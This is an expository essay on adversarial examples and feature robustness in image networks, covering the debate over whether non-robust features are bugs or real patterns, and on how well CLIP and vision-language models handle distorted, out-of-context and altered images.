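Networks respond to patterns that people cannot see. An adversarial example is an ordinary input, such as a photograph of a panda, with a change that is too small for people to notice but makes a network answer wrongly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes alter features that really do predict the label, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as malfunctions. Such features could be right for generalising even though they would be wrong by human standards, because people don't use them.

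### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, the label y is 1 for one class (say, cats) and −1 for the other (dogs). A feature is useful if, for some ρ greater than zero,

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. This means that f tends to be higher for cats than for dogs. A feature is robustly useful if, for some γ greater than zero,

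E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where δ can be any sufficiently small change to the picture, and the minimum picks the most damaging one. A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.8. If small changes to the pictures can shift f by at most 0.3, the average can't fall below 0.5, and the feature is robust. If they can shift f by 2 in every picture, the average can fall to −1.2, and the feature then points to the wrong label.

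A pattern can be very faint and still predict the label well if it covers many pixels. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that each number, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.01 above its usual value in pictures of cats and 0.01 below it in pictures of dogs, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. A guess based on a single number would be right 52% of the time. Adding up all the numbers gives the right answer 99.7% of the time, but changing each by 0.02 is enough to reverse that answer. Real pixels aren't independent, so real patterns can't be this reliable, but the example shows how a predictive feature can be invisible and easy to reverse.

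Standard training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both lower the error. As Ilyas and colleagues put it, a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. Adversarial training separates the two kinds because it penalises a network for errors on the altered pictures.

### Learning about cats from pictures of birds

To test whether non-robust features generalise, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They altered each training picture very slightly so that an existing network put it in a different category, then relabelled it with that category. A picture of a bird might look unchanged but be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

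In one version, they chose the new category at random. In the other, they gave every image in a category the same new one, so every bird became a "cat" and every deer became a "dog". The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs from CIFAR-10 and from a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
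| Altered, with fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Networks score higher with random labels than with fixed labels, but the fixed-label scores are better evidence. The tiny changes may have added faint robust cues, such as a little more blue for aeroplanes, and the network can learn from these when the labels are random. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. With fixed labels, the visible content of the pictures would mislead the network. If it learned what birds look like, it would call ordinary birds "cats". It could recognise ordinary cats only if the invisible changes to the bird pictures had something in common with real photographs of cats.

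This is good evidence that networks can learn useful patterns that people don't notice. It also helps explain why a change designed to fool one network often fools others, since they may all have learned the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with fixed labels, and the designs that learned most from those pictures were fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

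But the test photographs came from the same collections as the original training photographs. The metal token in the chest X-rays would also have passed this test, because it predicted pneumonia well on new scans from the same hospitals. The experiment shows that the features are more than accidents of a particular training sample, but it does not show that they would still predict the label in other environments.

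### Adversarial examples with nothing to teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful feature. He looked for tiny changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same data. These changes led a newly trained network to the intended wrong answer at most 1.7% of the time, compared with 52% to 83% for the usual adversarial changes.

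He then repeated the fixed-label experiment on CIFAR-10, using each kind of change under two definitions of "small". One limits the change to any single number in the picture, and the other limits the overall size of the change. In the table, a network counts as following the faint pattern if it calls an ordinary cat a cat, and as following the visible object if it gives the cat the wrong label that cats had in training.

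| Changes to the training pictures | Limit on | Follows the faint pattern | Follows the visible object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual kind | each number | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's kind | each number | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Usual kind | overall size | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's kind | overall size | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A new network learned nothing about ordinary photographs from Nakkiran's changes. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, so fixing the bugs would not solve the whole problem. They also pointed out that we would expect another network to learn nothing from changes that fool only one network. Both replies are fair. However, Ilyas and colleagues added that networks trained with fixed labels follow the faint patterns more than the visible objects, and Nakkiran's results support this under only one of the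 two limits.

Nakkiran also made a dataset with no useful non-robust features, so adversarial examples can't come from them. Each picture is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple rule based on brightness would tolerate changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A network trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, could be fooled by changes of 0.01. It was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. Memorising wrong labels can therefore make a network fragile even if the data contain no useful non-robust features.

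He also considers the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, such as a cat's outline, we can invent another that agrees with it on every real photograph but reverses in the presence of a faint pattern that no real photograph contains. The invented feature is useful and non-robust, even though nothing about the data is fragile. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows roughly this kind of construction, but reply that such features couldn't explain their results, because a network trained on them would not have recognised ordinary photographs. So the experiment is better evidence for useful invisible patterns than the definition alone.

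### Sorting the bugs from the features

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist and try to tell them apart. They call an example an "adversarial bug" if it doesn't depend on adding or removing features of the data.

To classify an example, they train four more networks that differ from the original only in their random starting weights. They measure how much the four networks' average answer changes between the original picture and the altered one, then divide this by the typical difference between the answers for ordinary pictures of the two categories. A result near 1 means that the other networks also assign the altered picture to a different category, so the change has probably affected features of the data. A result near 0 means that the change exploits a flaw specific to the original network.

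A second test supports this interpretation. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered pictures, as they had done with the training pictures. A network that has learned a real feature of the data should still detect it after these changes. The network still gave 95.1% of the usual adversarial examples the wrong label they were designed to produce. It did so for only 3.9% of the examples made by Nakkiran's method, and it gave 85.7% of them their correct labels again.

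When only very small changes were allowed, a sizeable share of the successful examples were bugs. With larger changes, most used non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, and that their measure won't suit some architectures and datasets.

Crawford and colleagues also used the measure to examine another experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures so that they would contain only the features used by an adversarially trained network. An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt pictures resisted small changes much better than usual, which suggested that networks are fragile because of fragile features in the data. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with a stricter test, the network was right on only 2.0% of altered pictures, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. They think this is because the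 rebuilt pictures still contain non-robust features.

A pattern that appears in all five networks is not peculiar to one set of weights. But the networks share a design, a training procedure and a dataset, and any of these could have produced the pattern.

### Do the patterns help with other kinds of learning?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, vary the training procedure. They argue that a truly useful feature should help with many kinds of learning and not only with predicting labels. Their comparison includes three methods that learn from pictures without labels:

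- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar representations to different versions of the same picture
- masked image modelling, in which it fills in missing patches
- diffusion, in which it removes noise from a picture

One dataset was meant to contain only robust features and another only non-robust ones, both extracted from networks trained with labels. A simple classifier was then fitted to the representation that each training method produced. A feature's relative usefulness is this classifier's accuracy divided by the same method's accuracy on ordinary pictures. The overall score is the lowest of the four results.

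On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On a harder dataset with 200 categories, the non-robust features kept 0.645 of normal accuracy in training with labels but only 0.141 in diffusion, while the robust features kept 0.880 and 0.861. Adversarial examples transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between kinds of training. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a kind of training, not real features.

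The result makes it less likely that any good learner would discover these patterns. The source of the datasets doesn't by itself explain the difference, since the robust features also came from networks trained with labels and still transferred well. But the methods may favour robust features. Training a network to remove noise does little to reward preserving a faint pattern that looks like noise, even if the pattern reliably indicates a cat. Filling in a missing patch also depends more on large, visible structures than on tiny variations.

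The standard is also debatable. A feature that helps with only one task can still be the right one for that task, as neck length was for the pond owner who bought birds. Li and colleagues have shown that non-robust features are narrow, which is a reason to doubt that they would support many further predictions, but this doesn't show that the features predict the label unreliably.

### Superposition

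Another explanation is that the patterns come from how networks store features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples at least partly to superposition, in which a representation holds more features than it has dimensions.

Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in a network's internal activity. Two arrows on a sheet of paper can be at right angles, but a third can't be at right angles to both. Similarly, a layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. A network can still store 100 features there by letting their directions overlap, and the overlaps rarely matter if most of the features are absent from any given input.

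The overlaps matter if somebody exploits many of them at once. Suppose 50 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the feature for "cat". Raising one of them by 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the apparent strength of "cat", which is too little to affect the network's output much. Raising all 50 by 0.1 adds 0.5, and the network may respond as it would to a picture of a cat. The change to the picture would look like noise, because the 50 features have nothing in common except their overlap with "cat".

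Gorton and Lewis tested this in small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When features appeared more rarely, the networks packed in more of them and generally became more vulnerable to small changes. One exception was a range in which the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing.

Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on networks with more adversarial training, as expected if those networks pack in fewer features. This evidence is indirect, and the researchers could not change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed. They claim only that superposition is at least one cause of vulnerability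 to adversarial examples, though they take seriously the possibility that it is the main one.

If they are right, a faint "cat" pattern need not be a property of cats. But they still have to explain how a new network learned to recognise ordinary cats from altered pictures of birds. They answer that the changes activate overlapping combinations of useful features. This seems to work only if the new network packs its features in much the same way as the old one. That is possible, since networks with the same design often learn similar boundaries between classes, but the pattern would then be partly a product of how such networks store information.

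In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to combine this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. He proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features, so that it has fewer features to store. He gave a small artificial network 30 strong features, which he counted as robust, and 70 weak ones, counted as non-robust. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of the four levels of rarity he tried. With standard training, it kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

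The match is perfect, but the experiment's design made that almost certain. A weak feature in this dataset never exceeds 0.2, while the changes allowed in training had a total size of roughly 1 by Elimadi's rule. Such a change could overwhelm a weak feature, so storing one had little benefit. The network also reconstructed its inputs rather than predicting labels, so "non-robust" here only means faint. Elimadi acknowledges that his dataset is an approximation and that the idea still needs testing on real networks. The two accounts are at least compatible, because a network could be fragile both in what it learns from the data and in how it stores what it learns.

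### Artefacts and real regularities

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that non-robust features carry predictive information that is reliably present in real data. He notes that researchers who were sceptical at first later replicated and extended the result. People may miss these features because our eyesight isn't sharp enough, or because we can't take in a pattern spread over a whole image. Neither limitation would count against the features. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see and we can't, and those markings are as real as the colour of the petals.

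Buckner also asks whether the features are real aspects of the world, and argues that deep learning needs a theory of artefacts. An artefact is a pattern that comes from the instrument or procedure rather than the thing under study. Lens flare, for example, is produced by the camera, but it still shows roughly where the sun was. An artefact may therefore be useful for prediction.

A faint pattern that predicts "cat" could come from the fine structure of fur, from the cameras, or from the way networks of a certain design process images. Only a pattern that comes from fur would be a good candidate for marking a natural kind. A pattern could come from the cameras if people photograph cats at home with phones and deer outdoors with long lenses, because each camera may leave its own trace in the picture. All three kinds of pattern would help a network on test photographs from the same collection,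 but a camera trace would mislead it on a photograph of a deer taken with a phone.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes a case in which a network succeeds through features that generalise well but that people can't easily recognise and have no concept for. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans problem, because successful prediction has then outpaced scientific understanding. It is the opposite of what machine learning researchers call a Clever Hans problem, in which a network succeeds through subtle features that don't generalise beyond its data. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's posture.

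One of Boge's examples is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, its predictions were within experimental accuracy in two thirds of the test cases. He quotes a researcher who said that an AlphaFold system had improved predictions without directly increasing anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

Boge thinks that such networks have functional concept proxies rather than concepts. In his view, a concept is a stable but revisable representation that its owner can combine with others and keep enriching. A biology student may begin with only a vague idea of epigenetics and gradually connect it to prions, diabetes and antibiotics. A network trained for a single objective has little opportunity to do this. A functional concept proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in every task in some set, but not in some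 task outside the set. A network's proxy for "dog" might do everything that our concept does when we label photographs, but fail in a task that requires knowing how dogs relate to legs and fur.

This definition is useful for describing a network that does well on familiar tasks and fails strangely on others. It also lets us ask where a network's feature works without first deciding whether the feature is "really" a concept. But the definition is permissive. Boge accepts that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", though only because somebody designed it that way, whereas deep networks can develop proxies by themselves. We also can't tell from the definition whether an unfamiliar feature is sound. Clever Hans and a horse that really was smart would both get excellent scores for reasons that nobody understands.

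### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

Researchers have some evidence from chess that concepts unfamiliar to people were sound. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without imitating human games, and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and people did not, and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

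They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which must be useful for some task and contain nothing irrelevant. They represent it as a direction v in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had rejected. They then looked for the simplest v (the one whose entries have the smallest total size) such that

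v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred continuation and z⁻ its activity in a rejected one. A concept found in this way is something that increases, or stays higher, when AlphaZero follows its plan. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

To check the method, they first used a simpler version of it to find concepts that people had already labelled. The inequality held for 99% of new examples when the concept was the presence of a particular piece, 92% when it was one of a standard set of strategic themes, and 76% when it was taken from Stockfish, another chess program.

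The search for new concepts produced many candidates, some of which were already familiar or applied to only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore used two filters:

1. Teachability. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, comparing the result with training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
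2. Novelty. They compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated some of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one position, most players would capture on the kingside, the half of the board where both kings start. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and begins to regroup its pieces on the other side, which Schut and colleagues describe as the only plan that keeps its advantage. They say the discovered concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that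 go against traditional principles. People may reject such plans early because they have learned which ideas belong in which positions.

The study tested only four players, all among the best in the world, so it doesn't show that ordinary players could learn the same concepts. Some of the improvement might have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers also chose concepts that were easy to teach to another network, so the result is weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. But the study does show that a concept can be unfamiliar to experts without being an artefact. This is easier to establish in chess than with photographs, because a bad plan tends to lose games whatever anyone thinks of it.

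### Telling an artefact from a discovery

No outcome comparable to winning a game can confirm that a faint pattern in photographs is a right feature, so we have to rule out the other explanations one at a time. The easiest check is to train more networks from different random starts. If only one of them responds to the pattern, it is a bug. If they all do, the next step is to change the networks' design and the kind of training. If networks still respond to the pattern after these changes, it is unlikely to be a product of one way of processing images, but it may be real even if they don't, since some kinds of training discard faint details.

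Neither check can detect a pattern left by the camera, because every network learned from the same photographs. Detecting one requires photographs from somewhere else, such as those Korot and colleagues used when they tested their retina network at a different hospital. A controlled comparison would be better still. A researcher could photograph the same cat with two cameras, then photograph a cat and a deer with one camera under the same conditions. A pattern that comes from the cat should appear in both pictures of the first pair and only in the cat picture of the second.

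A discovery should also lead to further predictions. If the pattern comes from fur, it should weaken when the cat is out of focus, and cat and deer hairs should differ in some way under a microscope. If the pattern comes from the camera instead, it should also appear, for instance, in pictures of furniture taken with the same phone.

Teaching the feature to people is a harder test. If they can then solve new problems with it, as the grandmasters did, that is strong evidence for the feature. Their failure would be only weak evidence against it, because people may not be able to see the feature.

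## Does training on web-scale data give vision models the right features?

One way to stop a network from relying on the traces of a particular camera is to train it on pictures from so many cameras, places and styles that few accidental patterns hold in all of them. Since about 2021, researchers have done this by collecting hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, along with the text next to them.

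### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI released CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, in 2021. It learned from 400 million images with captions. One network turns each image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and another turns each caption into a vector of the same length. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of images with their captions and compute the similarity s(i, j) between every image i and every caption j.
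2. Convert each image's similarities into probabilities. The probability of caption j is exp(s(i, j)/τ) divided by the sum of exp(s(i, k)/τ) over all captions k in the batch, where τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best match.
3. Adjust both networks to raise the probability of the caption that really came with the image, and do the same from captions to images.

Suppose a batch has three captions, and a picture of a cow has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with each of the others. If τ is 0.05, its own caption gets a probability of 79%. Training raises that probability by making the picture's vector more like its own caption's vector and less like the other two.

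CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel" and picking the closest. It can therefore sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories without training on ImageNet's labels.

A caption contains more information than a single label, but training CLIP to match images with captions doesn't stop it from using grass to recognise cows. If most pictures with "cow" in the caption show a pasture, grass helps to find the right caption. Some captions also mention the pasture, which encourages CLIP to represent the animal and the grass separately, but it can still use one as evidence for the other.

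### Effective robustness

CLIP attracted attention because it did well on pictures that networks trained on ImageNet often misclassify. These included black and white sketches, renditions such as paintings and sculptures, and new photographs of ImageNet's categories. Its success on sketches suggested that it relied more on shape than those networks did.

Raw accuracy on sketches is a poor measure of this, because networks that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on sketches too. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed "effective robustness" in 2020. Let a(f) be model f's accuracy on the ordinary test and b(f) its accuracy on the out-of-distribution test. Researchers fit a curve β to a set of standard models, so that β(a) is the out-of-distribution accuracy we would expect from a model with ordinary accuracy a. Then

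effective robustness of f = b(f) − β(a(f)).

For example, suppose standard models with 70% accuracy on photographs get 30% on sketches, and those with 80% get 40%. We would expect a model with 75% on photographs to get 35% on sketches. If it gets 60%, its effective robustness is 25 points. A model with 85% on photographs and 45% on sketches has an effective robustness of zero, although it beats all the standard models on sketches.

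CLIP had high effective robustness by this measure. But the formula uses ImageNet as the ordinary distribution for every model, and CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet. A network trained on equal numbers of photographs and sketches might do equally well on both, and its effective robustness would then be high even though neither kind of picture was new to it.

### Were the test pictures still new?

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language during training, the use of language during testing, and the loss function. They found that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause, and that the other four contributed little or nothing. They also made a version of ImageNet that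 includes the photographs' original Flickr captions, so that researchers can compare training on labels with training on captions using the same images.

This is evidence against the idea that CLIP is robust because language taught it human concepts. It doesn't show how diverse pictures help. They may teach a network features that work in any style, or they may simply include the styles used in the test.

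Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tried to separate these explanations by removing training pictures that were too similar to the test pictures. They removed any web picture that was more similar to a test picture than the closest ImageNet picture was. CLIP models trained on the remaining pictures lost little accuracy, and they still generalised far better than ImageNet networks with the same ordinary accuracy. They conclude that high similarity to the test sets can't be the whole explanation.

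However, removing the closest matches still leaves many other sketches in the training data. In 2024 the same group removed whole visual styles, training CLIP models on natural photographs and testing them on renditions. They found that training examples in the same style as the test images explained a significant part of the usual performance. The two results are compatible, because a model may need sketches in its training data without needing a near-copy of each test sketch.

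Training on many styles could still lead a network to better features. Suppose that texture identifies the object in 95% of photographs but only 10% of sketches, while shape identifies it in 85% of both. If a network could use only one, shape would be more accurate on average once sketches made up more than about 12% of the training pictures. But a large network could use texture for photographs and shape for sketches, which is more accurate on the training data than using either alone. Its high scores on both styles wouldn't tell us how it would do on a style missing from its training data, such as embroidery.

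### Distortions that the web does not contain

A better test would use pictures unlike anything in the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to make one in *LAION-C*. They point out that the blurred and noisy pictures in ImageNet-C are no longer new to models trained on web data, because such pictures are common on the web. They easily found similar examples in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions.

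They designed six artificial distortions instead, each with five strengths, and applied them to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures. The other five redraw it with short vertical lines, shift bands of it sideways, lighten and darken alternate squares, or cover it with geometric shapes or with small patches from other photographs ("stickers").

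Nineteen people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose a category. The next table gives accuracy over all five levels, where guessing would score about 6%. ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet, EVA-G is a large vision transformer, and GPT-4o is OpenAI's multimodal model from 2024. The last column gives the best participant's accuracy for each distortion.

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
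|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 42.8% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 45.4% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Shifted bands | 20.8% | 65.1% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Light and dark squares | 23.4% | 80.1% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 54.2% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 36.5% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Average | 19.9% | 54.1% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

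A few years earlier, people had been far better than networks at recognising distorted pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers, and that models have improved on unfamiliar distortions too. This is the strongest evidence for large-scale training, since familiarity with the test is a much less plausible explanation for these results.

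It isn't clear how new the distortions were, though. By a standard measure of the distance between two collections of images, LAION-C was further from web data than ImageNet-C (about 70 compared with 40). But the measure relied on the features of a CLIP model, so it could miss differences that CLIP ignores. Li and colleagues also treat the low scores as evidence that the distortions were new, but a picture can be hard to recognise just because the distortion has destroyed information. They partly answer this objection by training a model on the distortions. Its accuracy on mosaics, for instance, rose from 45.2% to 80.6%, so the pictures still contained information that the model had not been using.

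EVA-G's lead over people comes almost entirely from the last three distortions, where it averages 77% and the average person 39%. On the first three, it averages 58% and the average person 55%. Shapes and stickers hide most of the object, and more than 90% of it at the highest level. Li and colleagues suggest that models like EVA may be good at this because they learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. If so, this kind of distortion was less new to them than it seems.

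They also think that some models recognise the covered objects from what remains of the background. For example, a model that sees only a strip of sea can guess "boat" and often be right. The test favours this strategy because the pictures come from ImageNet's validation set and the distortions don't move any object to an unusual place. The web-trained networks had received further training on ImageNet, so they could have learned which backgrounds go with which categories in that dataset.

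Models and people also made different mistakes. No family of models scored above about 0.45 for agreement with people, on a scale where 0 means that two observers agree no more than by chance and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures. When Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, CLIP lost accuracy in much the same proportions as people did, but that similarity evidently doesn't extend to every kind of damage to a picture.

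It is also unclear how much of the success comes from training on the web. Two of the smaller vision transformers that Li and colleagues tested have almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures (85.4% and 85.5%), as a comparison of effective robustness requires. The one that started as a CLIP model trained on LAION, a web dataset, scored 36.4% on LAION-C, while the one first trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored 47.1%. This is only one comparison, and it is imperfect because the models also differ in how finely they divide a picture into patches.

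### Animals in unusual places

If backgrounds help models on LAION-C, we need tests in which the background is misleading. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports how OpenAI's CLIP did on Waterbirds:

| Bird | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

A mismatched background lowers CLIP's accuracy by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 points for landbirds. CLIP wasn't trained on the Waterbirds training set, so it must have learned the connection between birds and places from the web. Still, it gets most of the mismatched pictures right, so it doesn't rely on the background alone.

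Wang and colleagues' CounterAnimal dataset (2024) uses real photographs instead of collages. As *SwordBench* (2026) describes it, the dataset covers 45 kinds of animal, with photographs from iNaturalist, a wildlife photo-sharing app. One half shows each animal against a common background and the other against an uncommon one, such as a polar bear on grass. Every CLIP model in the original comparison did at least 5 points worse on the uncommon half, according to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025).

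This gap is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks, for two reasons. Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds partly because a CLIP model's accuracy dropped between them, so some gap was inevitable for that model. The two halves may also differ in more than background. For example, a polar bear on grass may be further from the camera or facing away from it.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* tests this directly by removing the backgrounds from the animal images. For some models the gap barely changed, staying at about 10 points for one large CLIP model and about 6 for another. The paper argues that reliance on the background can't be the only cause of the gap in these models.

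*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masks groups of related pixels and measures how the model's answer changes. It reaches a stronger conclusion, attributing the drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal mainly to differences in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between similar animals. If this is right, CounterAnimal reveals a real weakness of CLIP models, but that weakness isn't mainly a reliance on backgrounds. A model that can't recognise a bear from behind needs more pictures of bears from behind, and training it to separate bears from snow wouldn't help much.

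CLIP may even be less prone to such shortcuts than older classifiers. *From What to How* (2025) finds CLIP models more robust to spurious visual correlations than linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models more robust than smaller ones. But CLIP did much worse when a category's name was ambiguous, as with "crane" (a bird or a machine), or when the picture contained writing. Both problems are understandable in a model trained on captions. For example, a jar labelled "honey" probably has "honey" in its caption too, so reading the label helps the model match the picture to its caption, but misleads it if the jar actually contains nails.

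### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

Since 2023 or so, many people have used vision models mainly as parts of chatbots. A vision-language model (VLM) connects an image network, often trained similarly to CLIP, to a large language model that answers questions about the picture. The language model's own knowledge can act as a shortcut.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, such as by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked vision language models to count. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05% overall and 2.12% for animals' legs, and about 76% of all their answers would have been right for the normal version.

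In this task, the number of visible legs is the right feature by definition, because that is what the question is about. Species is a very reliable shortcut, since nearly every photographed dog has four legs. Accuracy on unaltered pictures therefore can't show whether a model is counting the legs or recalling how many a dog usually has.

The image network may have detected the extra leg even when the chatbot left it out of its answer. Vo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of the image network in one small VLM, LLaVA-OneVision. The classifier told four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.71%, about the same as guessing, and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the image network detects.

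This resembles the Waterbirds networks, which represented the bird but based their predictions on the background. The evidence is a little weaker here because an image generator had added the fifth legs, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of the editing instead of counting legs.

These results are from 2025, and models have improved. Vo and colleagues also tested GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025. It averaged 30.72%, with 84.72% on chess pieces but only 4.76% on animals. By October 2026, ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro had the best reported score on the benchmark, above 80%. However, the benchmark has been public since 2025, so later models may have trained on its pictures or similar ones.

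A newer test is less encouraging. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a parrot with two legs and the same parrot with four. It tested 16 VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from mid-2026. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, though these scores slightly overstate how well one person would do, because each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people.

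Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% on altered ones, behind two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). Someone choosing among these models by accuracy on ordinary pictures would have picked the one that relied most on remembered numbers.

When the models were wrong, they gave the normal number 77% of the time. Guessing at random among each question's three wrong options would have produced it only a third of the time, so bad counting alone doesn't explain the mistakes. The models were particularly bad when a part was missing, giving the normal number for about two thirds of these pictures, compared with 22% to 36% of those with an added part. Missing parts are also more important in practice, because a model may encounter a real three-legged dog but not a real five-headed giraffe.

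Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models look more carefully:

- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points.
- A warning that the pictures might be digitally altered also raised it by 4.3 points.
- Letting four of the models reason before answering raised their average by 3.8 points.
- Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models seem to get the species from the picture.

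They also increased the weight that 14 open models gave to the relevant part of the picture, which raised accuracy by 3.3 points. The models already had this part of the picture, so they must have left some of the evidence unused. None of these gains closes more than a tenth of the gap with people. However, the main test was run with reasoning switched off, and the reasoning experiment didn't include Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna. Stronger models that reason at length or zoom in on the picture may do considerably better.

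### What a high score rules out

Each of these tests breaks some connections between features and labels and leaves others intact. A shortcut that relies on an intact connection can still succeed:

| Test | What it changes | A shortcut that could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches and paintings | The style of the picture | A separate rule for each style seen in training |
| LAION-C | The pixels | Recognising the object's usual background |
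| CounterAnimal | The background, and perhaps the viewpoint | Recognising the animal by its fur alone |
| CounterCount | The number of parts | Noticing signs of editing and avoiding the normal number |

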